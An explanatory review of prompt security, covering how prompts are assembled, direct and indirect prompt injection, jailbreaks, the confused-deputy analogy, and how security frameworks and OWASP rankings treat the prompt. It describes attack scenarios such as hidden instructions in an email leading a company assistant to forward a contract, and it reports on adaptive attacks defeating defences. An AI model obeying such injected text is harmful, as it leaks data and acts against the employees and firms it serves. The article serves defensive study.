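# Prompt security within the wider security of generative AI

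## What is a prompt, and why is it a security problem?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in response to an input. Most of those that companies use for mail and documents are built on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. A prompt is all the text the model receives for one response, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, any documents the application fetches and the results of any actions the system has already taken. Prompt security means controlling which text can steer such a system and what information leaves through that text.

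"Prompt security" is a new term, used most by companies that sell products under that name. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Prompt Security?* defines it as protecting AI systems from unintended behaviour or exploitation through prompts, and acknowledges that the terminology is still evolving. It also claims that other safeguards become easier to bypass when nobody controls prompt behaviour. The company sells prompt controls, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim. Whether the claim is right depends on what goes into a prompt and how well a model can identify where each part came from.

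### How an application puts a prompt together

A model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), although the screen shows separate messages. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to run them, describes the conversion. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A template then writes the list out as one string and inserts markers that show where a message starts or who is speaking. Models learn these markers in training. The markers differ even between two models trained from the same base, and a model given the wrong ones performs drastically worse. An older version of the documentation, *Templates for Chat Models*, states that language models have no intrinsic special handling for roles.

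Developers still rely on roles to determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony response format lists the order to follow when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. An email arrives as tool output, so it should never override the user's instructions. Training makes the model more likely to follow this order but doesn't guarantee that it will.

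A prompt can contain much more text than the user's request. Suppose a firm gives its employees an assistant that reads their incoming mail, searches the firm's internal files and can send mail. This assistant is an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out several steps using tools, which are functions outside the model, such as search. An employee in purchasing asks it to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates. The application begins the prompt with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It then adds a description of each tool, so that the model can request it in the correct format, and the assistant's memory, which consists of a few notes saved from earlier sessions. Next, it adds the employee's request.

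The model's first output is a request to open the supplier's mail. The application opens it and appends the full text to the prompt. The model's next output is a request for a file search, and the application appends the passages that match best, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then writes the reply and calls the mail tool. By this point the prompt may be several thousand words long. The employee wrote twenty of those words, and the rest can come from many different people.

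| Who can write into the prompt | What they write | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's developers | The system prompt | The application puts it first |
| The model's supplier | Standing instructions of its own, if the service has any | The service adds them ahead of the developers' |
| Makers of connected tools | Tool descriptions and tool results | The application loads the descriptions at the start and appends results after each call |
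| The employee | Requests, pasted text, attachments | The chat window |
| Colleagues | Internal files and shared notes | File search |
| Anyone who writes to the firm | Emails, attachments, calendar invitations | The mail tool |
| Outsiders whose documents the firm keeps | Contracts, CVs, brochures | File search |
| Anyone whose words ended up in a saved note | Memory entries | The application loads them in later sessions |
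| The model itself | Earlier answers and tool requests | They stay in the running conversation |

Several of these parties, including the easily overlooked toolmakers, have no account on the system and no authority to instruct it. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and notes that tool descriptions and outputs arrive in the same context as the instructions that govern the agent, and in the same natural language. A firm that connects an outside tool therefore lets the tool's maker write into the prompt. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) separates the trusted prompt, which the system's designer writes, from untrusted data, such as retrieved documents, tool results and web pages. This is a sensible distinction for a developer to make, but the model receives both in one stream.

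*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in conventional computing: all major computer architectures keep code and data in the same memory, which lets attackers smuggle in code disguised as data. Data execution prevention counters this in hardware by stopping the processor from running anything in a region marked as data. LLMs have no widely adopted equivalent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that delimiters around a document, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary.

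Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a text outweighed its role tags inside four open models. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, using identical passages of web text wrapped in each role's tags, so that a classifier could learn only the effect of the tags themselves. Then they took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' text as tool output. If the tags had determined the model's internal state, the classifiers should have scored that text near zero as user text. Instead, it scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text and never above 20 per cent as tool output.

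The mismatch also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give away a file by hiding text in a web page. The success rate was 2 per cent when the hidden text registered least strongly as the user's and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. The same method showed that the later a passage came in the sequence, the less it registered as system text, even when system tags were inserted. This may explain why long system prompts lose influence. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the team left larger ones to future work.

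### Injection and jailbreak

In direct prompt injection, a user's own input makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. Suppose the developers have told an assistant to stay within each employee's own projects, and someone in sales phrases a request so that the assistant searches the files on a pending merger. The attacker is an employee, and the victim is the firm.

Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the system. An outsider places instructions in a document, email or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. For the assistant, the attacker could be anyone who knows an employee's email address. The malicious email reaches the inbox, the employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, and the application adds the message to the prompt with the rest. The employee made an innocent request and is a victim along with the firm. The attacker may want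 a contract copied to an outside address, or only a favourable summary of a bad offer. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) brought this route to attention in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that people had until then assumed that the person prompting the model was its user. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built for the purpose.

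A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safety training should prevent. An employee who gets the assistant to write a threatening letter to a former colleague has jailbroken it, and the colleague is the victim. The model's supplier set the rule that the employee got around, and the employee could have tried the same thing on the bare model, with no mailbox or company files attached.

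Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularized the term prompt injection, complained in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024) that people kept using it for jailbreaking. According to maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he defines injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's safety filters. The US standards institute NIST had classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison called a mistake. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* lists two more catalogues that group them: the Top 10 of the software-security body OWASP, and MITRE ATLAS, a reference list of attacks on AI. Grouping them makes some sense, since both attacks work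 through crafted text and one email can contain both.

The separation is useful for choosing defences, though. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous content, but forwarding a contract is an ordinary task for an assistant. A model that refuses every jailbreak may still forward the contract when the wrong person asks.

### Keeping hostile text out and sensitive data in

Prompt security covers data leaks as well as text that steers the model, and these leaks often involve no attacker. For example, a payroll clerk might paste a salary table into the assistant to have it tidied up. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the clerk has sent the salaries outside the organisation. The assistant might also quote a rival's price when answering a supplier because its file search found both offers.

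Cato Networks' *What Is Secure Prompt Engineering?* covers both jobs in one definition, making systems harder to manipulate and less likely to expose sensitive information, and adds that a well-made prompt cannot secure an application by itself. Expel's *What is prompt security?* instead pairs injection with "prompt poaching", the theft of prompts, which it treats as intellectual property. Two products sold as "prompt security" could therefore easily do different things.

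Preventing data leaks and catching hostile instructions require different tools. Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data and blocks it from going where the rules don't allow. It can stop a salary table, but it would miss a hostile email that contains no sensitive data. A classifier that looks for hostile instructions can catch that email, but it would let the salary table through.

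They overlap when an attacker steers the model to get data out. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reduces this case to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The company assistant meets all three by design. If it could not send mail, an attacker could still make it produce a distorted summary, but would have no obvious way to get the contract out. Willison adds that the rule covers only data theft, and that agents with tools can do other harm.

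### The database and the deputy

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a web shop carelessly pastes a visitor's input into an SQL query, the visitor can type SQL and have the database execute it. In a June post, Willison (2025) wrote that both attacks arise because the application concatenates everything, and that an LLM cannot take into account where its tokens came from.

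The remedy in databases is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot and passes the visitor's text separately, as the value for that slot. The structure of the command is fixed before the value arrives, so nothing in the value can become a command.

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work for LLMs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, who directs the NCSC's platforms research, observed that experienced web-security people misunderstand prompt injection because it looks like SQL injection. A SQL database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, whereas an LLM does not separate the two and only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions and marking the data are all attempts to add this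 separation to a technology that lacks it.

Researchers had already tried to apply the database remedy to prompts. One attempt, *StruQ* (2024), takes its name from "structured queries". Willison reports that a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later bypassed twelve defences, including StruQ, by adapting its attacks to each one.

David C prefers another comparison, the confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission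 to write in that directory, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The code had been correct when it was written. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's position, in which it "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" but could not specify which authority to use. His colleagues first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The lasting fix was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler holds a capability for its statistics file and uses one supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

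The company assistant is a deputy in the same position. It acts with the employee's access to files and mail, but it also takes in text from strangers who have neither. Hardy's colleagues could rebuild the compiler so that every request named its authority. But when the assistant's model produces a request to send mail, nothing in that request reliably shows whose text prompted it. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that injection will remain a risk even after all the chosen safeguards are in place, and that a system that cannot tolerate this residual risk may be a poor use for an LLM. He puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and which better defaults made rare only after a decade of breaches.

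### What training and design can still do

The NCSC post is more guarded than some of the coverage. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the post's author argued the usual mitigations are "doomed to failure". He wrote that injection may never be totally mitigated, and he recommended marking outside content as data because it makes attacks harder. The argument from next-token prediction is also weaker than it may seem. Models that only predict tokens learn many distinctions that nobody built in, such as the one between French and English, and they might learn to tell an order from a quotation of an order quite well. Unlike a parameterised query, however, prediction cannot guarantee this separation for every input.

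Defences can help a good deal even if they can't guarantee security. Developers can train a model to give more weight to instructions from trusted positions. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk without eliminating it, though researchers have tested the method mainly on models outside deployed agents. *Twin Agent* (2026) also finds that training helps, but that adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the particular defence, still get through. It reports that successful attacks on the latest and strongest models seem to require fairly long injected text, which designers can use to their advantage.

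Other work changes the system around the model. In one pattern, a model without tools reads the untrusted material, and a separate model holds the privileges. In the company assistant, the first model could read the supplier's mail and fill in a short form with the order number and the date requested, and the model that can send mail would receive only the form. This makes the agent less flexible, because sources that are kept apart are harder to combine.

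Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can do damage through the values an agent passes to its tools, even when the data contains no instructions. For example, an assistant that follows only an employee's instructions can still copy the wrong account number from a fraudulent invoice into a message to the accounts department.

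The remaining disagreement is largely about what failure rate is acceptable. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection an unsolved problem and listed the defences in the company's Atlas browser, including new training, overlapping guardrails and attack detection. Willison replies that 99 per cent is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will keep looking for the attacks that get through. His argument is persuasive where attackers can keep trying freely and a single success is ruinous. It is weaker where failed attempts leave traces, which David C expects will often happen because an attacker probably has to refine an attack before it works.

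Stuckey called the overall approach defence in depth, meaning several safeguards arranged so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. For the company assistant, these might be a filter on incoming mail, a model trained to rank the employee's instructions above those in the mail, an account that cannot open payroll files, a DLP check on outgoing messages and a person who approves mail to new addresses. Willison worries that the phrase creates a false sense of security, and it can if the safeguards share a weakness. For example, the same text may get past a mail filter built on an LLM and manipulate the assistant behind it. The block on payroll files does not share this weakness, because it works the same way whatever the mail contains.

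## Where do security frameworks place the prompt?

Securing the company assistant involves checking prompts, but also protecting the servers it runs on, deciding which files it may search and vetting the software it came with. A security framework divides this work into areas, so that an organisation can give each area an owner and notice any area without one. The frameworks for generative AI differ in where they place the prompt.

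### Palo Alto Networks' five areas

In *Secure AI by Design*, Ralston sets out five areas on behalf of Palo Alto Networks, where he is chief technology officer for network security. One of them, input and output integrity, covers the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Attackers disguise hostile instructions or split them across several inputs, so Ralston recommends validating inputs and sanitising outputs. In the company assistant, validation would mean checking the supplier's email before the model reads it, and sanitising would mean removing a malicious link from the reply.

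The data lifecycle area covers the data that trains or feeds a model, and the model itself as intellectual property. In Ralston's example, an attacker tampers with the data behind a RAG application so that the application sends users to malicious websites. He calls that data "training data", although RAG does not train the model. A poisoned document starts as a data problem in storage and becomes an input problem when the application retrieves it.

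System infrastructure means the computers and the software supply chain. Attackers may want the computers for their processing power alone. Ralston recommends ordinary remedies for infrastructure risks, such as security audits, multi-factor authentication and secure coding. Governance covers transparency, explainability and alignment with the organisation's values, as well as precautions against false output and drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves.

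In the remaining area, adversarial threat defence, Ralston covers attackers who use generative AI themselves to write personalised phishing emails, find vulnerabilities or imitate a voice. An invoice that a fraudster generates with a model to fool someone in accounts belongs here, while one that steers the company's AI assistant belongs under input integrity. The area's name is easy to misread because "adversarial" often describes attacks on models in AI security. MITRE ATLAS, for example, takes its name from an "adversarial threat landscape" of attacks on AI systems. A firm that buys "adversarial defence" to protect its models could therefore get a phishing filter instead.

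Ralston warns against reducing generative AI security to narrow cases such as prompt injection. He has a commercial reason to do so, since his employer sells products for these areas. He recommends its Precision AI technology in all five and ends by pitching three product lines. The warning is still sound, because a thief can copy training data and a compromised software package can run hostile code without anyone writing a hostile prompt. However, his closing list renames the input and output area "Prompt Injection", which is the kind of narrowing he warns against. His outline also leaves out the permissions of a model's tools, which determine whether the company assistant can send a contract to a stranger.

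Palo Alto Networks divides the subject in more than one way. Its *What Is Generative AI Security?* repeats the five areas, then lists six types of generative AI security, including prompt security. It equates prompts with user inputs, which would exclude the supplier's email. Yet its illustration of prompt security includes sandboxing and access controls, which would fit better under infrastructure.

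### IBM, NIST and Google

IBM's framework also has five areas: data, model, usage, infrastructure and governance. In *Generative AI security requires a solid framework*, Reed puts monitoring for prompt injection under usage, along with checking outputs for sensitive data. Agents with excessive permissions come under model, and access control comes under infrastructure. If a malicious email got the company assistant to forward a contract, three teams might each be responsible for part of the failure. Reed wrote the article for IBM's website, and it recommends an IBM monitoring product.

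NIST sorts the subject by what an organisation is trying to do. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, has three focus areas. Secure means protecting the components of AI systems, Defend means using AI to improve cyber defence, and Thwart means building resilience against attackers who use AI. Thwart is close to what Ralston calls adversarial threat defence. For each focus area, the draft goes through the outcomes that NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework groups under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome under "protect" is about managing identities and credentials. For Secure, the advice is to give an AI system its own credentials so that the organisation can trace what the system did.

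The draft is far from final, and its name is changing. Megas and colleagues released it on 16 December 2025 as the Cyber AI Profile, with comments due by 30 January 2026. NIST's project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", but the linked draft keeps the old name. The change looks like a find-and-replace, since the page also refers to "Generative SI" and "an 'Cyber SI Profile'", and the three focus areas are unchanged. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) shows an initial public draft, another workshop and a final version still to come. In April NIST was considering four options for the draft's priority ratings, including dropping them, so a firm that plans around the December ratings may have to redo its plans.

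Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) starts from risks, which Google maps to the components of a system. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) count 15 of these risks in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*. SAIF also separates those who create models from those who consume them, and version 2.0 added agents. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, call SAIF vendor-specific and say its guidelines depend on proprietary infrastructure. However, they compare frameworks to introduce their own, which is the only one they list without a key limitation.

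| Framework | Where the prompt belongs | What the framework covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks' five areas | Input and output integrity; stored documents also come under the data lifecycle | Inputs and outputs, data, infrastructure, governance, attackers who use AI | The permissions of a model's tools |
| IBM's five areas | Usage; agents' permissions come under the model | Data, model, live use, infrastructure, governance | Attackers who use generative AI against the firm |
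| NIST's draft profile | No focus area of its own; Secure is the closest | Protecting AI, defending with AI, resisting attackers who use AI | The wider responsible use of AI, which NIST covers in a separate framework |
| Google's SAIF | No area of its own; Google maps risks to system components | 15 risks, for creators and consumers of models | Retiring old systems; links to outside laws and standards |

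### Why an area is not a layer

In defence in depth, each layer is a safeguard on the path that an attack takes. Governance is not on the path between an attacker and a file, so the five areas are not five successive layers of defence.

Suppose an outsider's email contains hidden text that directs the assistant to a contract. A filter checks the email before the model reads it. If the model requests the contract, the file system checks whether the assistant's account may open it. If the model puts the contract into a reply, DLP software checks the outgoing message. Any of these three checks can stop the attack. In Ralston's framework, the account check belongs to infrastructure, while the filter and the DLP check both belong to input and output integrity, so one area can contain two layers. The governance area might contain a policy that a person must approve mail to new addresses, but that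 policy has no effect until someone builds the approval step, which is the layer.

Suppose the filter and the account check each fail on one hostile email in ten. If they fail independently, one email in a hundred gets through both. Adding a policy that nobody has put into practice doesn't change that figure. A firm could therefore do some work in all five areas and still have only one layer of defense against this email. Governance is still important because it determines which layers the firm builds and who finds out when somebody switches one off.

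Other frameworks make it clearer that their parts are not a sequence of barriers. NIST draws its three focus areas as overlapping circles, and Batzolis and colleagues draw governance as a pillar beside the whole system. They also sorted 33 provisions from the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and an international standard by what each requires. All 22 that apply from the model's release onwards call for evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. This evidence is useful after an attack but does not block one. The sorting is rather rough, because the 22 include human oversight, and a person who has to approve a message can block it.

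Even genuine layers of defense can fail together if one system controls them. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the automated pipeline that deploys models. The attacker could then install a tampered model, falsify its test records, turn off the guardrails and silence the alerts.

The word "layer" can be confusing because papers use it differently. Batzolis and colleagues use it for phases in a system's life, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use it for groups of assets, such as the user interface or the model. A diagram with five such layers may contain no safeguards.

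### Drawing the boundaries for security

Batzolis and colleagues argue that existing frameworks draw their boundaries in the wrong places for security. Lifecycle models follow the engineers' workflow and governance frameworks follow the logic of regulation, so both can group activities that face different attackers. The researchers propose drawing a boundary wherever there is a significant change in who can attack, what they can reach or how they get access.

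Their worked example comes from training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model from sample instructions and answers, while alignment, in their sense, teaches it from people's preferences among answers. The two are open to different attacks, though engineers often treat them as one stage. An attacker has to tamper with the samples to corrupt fine-tuning, and with the preferences or the model that learns them to corrupt alignment, so checking the samples would not reveal a corrupted preference.

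This rule produces 32 stages, from collecting data to retiring the system. It divides the handling of prompts into separate stages for retrieval, inference (running the model on a prompt), input validation, output filtering and permission control. Input validation is separate from inference because a filter has its own weaknesses, and an attacker can probe it to work out its rules. Permission control is separate partly because several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. For example, the company assistant may read contracts and send mail, but it would leak a contract by mailing it to an outsider.

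For this assistant, the finer division is more useful than a single area for inputs and outputs. A firm could have a good mail filter but badly chosen permissions, and a framework with a separate stage for permissions would make this easier to spot.

The scheme handles indirect injection less well. It counts prompt injectors among the end users, who hold legitimate credentials, and pairs outside attackers with perimeter and supply-chain controls. But an outsider can inject a prompt by emailing the assistant, which requires no credentials. The controls that could stop the message, such as input validation and permission limits, are the ones the scheme pairs with end users.

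The scheme is also untested. Batzolis and colleagues derived it from earlier literature, and they present the attacks they mapped onto it as illustrations, not validation. Nobody has yet shown that firms using finer stages suffer fewer breaches. A firm would have to track 53 units, made up of 32 stages, 12 operational categories and 9 governance categories. Batzolis and colleagues concede that this is a burden and suggest starting with the four main phases.

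### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP addresses how much effort the prompt deserves by ranking risks. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) traces how each entry has moved since 2025.

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | What it means | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
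| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential or personal data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, data or software from outside are compromised | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts data or a model to change its behaviour | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or exhausts the service | 10 |
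| 7 | Misinformation | False but credible output influences a decision or an action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text leaks | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The stores that RAG searches have flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

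Excessive agency rose three places on the OWASP list as more firms deployed agents. Invicti calls this the biggest climb on the list, although its own figures show unbounded consumption climbing four. The categories overlap a good deal. For example, an email that gets the company assistant to send out a contract involves prompt injection, information disclosure and possibly excessive agency. The assistant also falls under OWASP's separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, which treats the model as an actor and not just as a component of an application.

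The entry on hidden context applies to the text developers write into a prompt. According to SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume outsiders can discover this text. They should keep passwords and access tokens out of it and not rely on it alone to decide who may do what.

Earlier editions of the list relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, as its co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. The team built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86 per cent) had enough detail to use. The practitioners' vote counted for about three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for the rest, because the project leaders feared that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

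Practitioners voted prompt injection the top LLM risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

It isn't clear how the weighting kept prompt injection first. If the project had averaged the ranks, with a weight of 0.75 on the vote and 0.25 on the data, prompt injection would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so if it came second in both, its average would have been 2, ahead of prompt injection. The project may have combined scores instead, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank, but Invicti says that prompt injection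 kept its place mainly because of a "defense effect", which is OWASP's explanation for its low count in the data.

### Do practitioners overrate prompt injection?

OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because security teams fight injection so hard. Defences can reduce the number of successful attacks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a RAG chatbot in a sandbox with 50 hostile prompts, running each three times. When they stripped markup from the retrieved documents and marked the documents off from the rest of the prompt, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 80 to 15 per cent. However, the chatbot used one small model, and the test did not include attackers who adapted to the new defences. It can't show that defences account for a low count across thousands of records.

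The explanation also conflicts with OWASP's other claims. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model, and Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are at detecting them. If he is right, successful injections should be common. They might still cause few recorded incidents if firms contain the damage, but the low number would then be due to restrictions around the model rather than success in fighting injection itself.

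Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP takes this as a sign that practitioners underestimate misinformation, yet when the same record shows little prompt injection, OWASP concludes that the record is incomplete. Both conclusions could be right, but they need separate evidence. Without it, no incident count could move prompt injection from first place, because a high count would be taken to confirm that it is dangerous and a low count to confirm that teams are preventing it.

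Practitioners may overrate injection because it is the oldest and best-known attack specific to LLMs, and people tend to give familiar dangers too much weight. Many of those involved in the ranking also sell defences. OWASP lists security companies among its sponsors, Palo Alto Networks says it contributed to the list, and Steve Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. But commercial interest doesn't explain the ranking very well, because these companies can sell products against most of the ten risks. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, used the same announcement to highlight excessive agency.

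A third possibility is that the databases record injection badly. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM components, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 by hand, using OWASP's 2025 categories and allowing more than one label for each advisory. They labelled 44 per cent as supply chain, 20 per cent as excessive agency and 18 per cent as prompt injection. Injection came third in this sample but missed the top ten in OWASP's own incident counts.

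The advisories' standard labels would have hidden much of this. They come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of flaws in code, and have no field to show whether an attack goes through a model. One advisory concerned a flaw that let an attacker run code through spacy-llm, a package for using LLMs in language processing. It was correctly labelled code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack could go through prompt templates and model-generated text. OWASP's classifiers read the records themselves, so they may have caught some cases like this one, but they could not recover details missing from the records.

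Many prompt injections may never be recorded. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, usually with the affected versions. If an injection in an email succeeds against an assistant that a firm built for its own use, there may be no product to list, and the firm has little reason to publicise the failure. If the attack only distorts a summary, the firm may not notice it.

The choice of database also affects the ranking. Shifat and colleagues studied advisories about software packages, so supply-chain flaws unsurprisingly came first. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public collection, counts research demonstrations and published vulnerabilities as incidents, and has an entry for each test in an LLM vulnerability scanner. It excludes harms that involve only bias or unfairness. These rules favour attacks that researchers like to demonstrate, such as injection. By contrast,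 OWASP's use of an AI-harm database probably raised misinformation's rank, since a wrong answer can cause harm without an attacker.

The evidence for the recording gap is stronger than the evidence for OWASP's explanation or for the claim that practitioners overrate the risk, but it covers only 100 advisories, too few to establish where injection should rank. A proper test would compare similar systems with and without defences and count attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

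Even a perfect count would measure only how often incidents happen. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score attacks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. An attack with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10, while one with likelihood 4 and impact 2 scores 8. Practitioners may therefore have good reason to rank an infrequent attack first if it can empty a company's file store.

The developers of the company assistant don't need to settle the ranking before acting. OWASP's main recommendation, much like the NCSC's, is to limit what a misled model may do and where its output can go. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can access.

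Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the principle but fears that firms will respond by adding gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on each run, so firms should invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. His objection works well against having a reviewer judge every action, but less well against a fixed permission such as the block on payroll files, which doesn't require anyone to review each request.

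## How well do prompt-level controls work?

When a supplier's email reaches the company assistant, software may clean the text, mark it as coming from outside, screen it for hostile instructions and check the model's reply. The employee's request may have to fit a template, and the model's developer may have trained it to rank instructions by source. Each control relies on an assumption about what attacks look like, and published results depend heavily on whether the attackers in the test could break that assumption.

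Tests usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds. In a test of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic published in July 2026, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. It succeeded in 0.56 per cent of its attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 tasks. The share of attempts matters most if an attacker gets only one try, and the share of tasks matters most if the attacker can keep trying.

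A good test also measures how many ordinary tasks the system completes with the control on, because a filter that blocked every email would have a perfect security score. Testers should report what the attacker knew as well. In a static attack, the attacker writes the text without seeing the defence, while in an adaptive attack they keep rewriting it until a version gets past.

### Cleaning and validating the input

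A filter can miss things in a text because the same letter may have several computer codes and some characters are invisible to readers. Normalising converts the text to one standard form, removes invisible characters and decodes encoded passages, so that later checks examine what the model will read. Validating rejects input of the wrong type, length or format. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) assigns this work to a "syntactic layer", which deals with text that is dangerous because of its encoding rather than its meaning. This layer also checks that the model's tool requests have the format each tool requires.

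Validation works best on fields with a strict format. A box that accepts only a twelve-character order number leaves an attacker very little room, particularly if successful attacks on the strongest models need fairly long text, as *Twin Agent* suggests. The body of an email has no such format, so an attacker's polite request for a copy of a contract passes because its encoding and length are normal. Stricter cleaning would catch a few more attacks but would also damage legitimate mail, such as a message in Greek or one containing code.

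Software that checks messages one at a time can also miss an attack spread over several. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which each message looks harmless and only the whole conversation reveals the hostile purpose. They propose that the firewall keep each session's history and look for such patterns, although detecting them often requires another LLM. All seven work for the security company NeuralTrust, and their paper presents a design but no measurements.

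### Fixed templates

A stricter form of validation lets users make only the requests that an expert has written in advance. Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia (2025) built one such tool, PromptShield, in *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm*. It compares the user's request with a store of standard prompts. If it finds a match, it replaces both the user's wording and the current system prompt with the expert's versions. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

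To test PromptShield, researchers had GPT-4o label 493 events from Amazon cloud logs as malicious or legitimate. They scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious events found and has a maximum of 1. With a simple prompt, the score was 0.76. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers added two misleading rules to the system prompt, and rose to 0.93 with PromptShield's template.

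These results are weaker evidence of security than they seem. The template scored higher than the simple prompt did without any attack, so it must have done more than stop the injection. It included extra rules for classifying events, such as counting unauthorised access as malicious. It also kept one of the two injected rules, a rule that roughly matched how the researchers had labelled that kind of error. A fairer comparison would have added the same extra rules to the simple prompt and then attacked both versions.

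The researchers also put their injection in the system prompt, which an outsider cannot normally edit, and replacing the system prompt removes anything hostile in it. In the company assistant, a template could fix the employee's request as "summarise this email", but the supplier's email would still follow, including any injection it contained. Templates can therefore do a lot against direct injection but very little against indirect injection. They also remove most of the assistant's flexibility, because employees can only ask for things the experts foresaw. That may be acceptable in a tool that sorts security logs, but it would make a general office assistant almost useless.

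### Marking text that comes from outside

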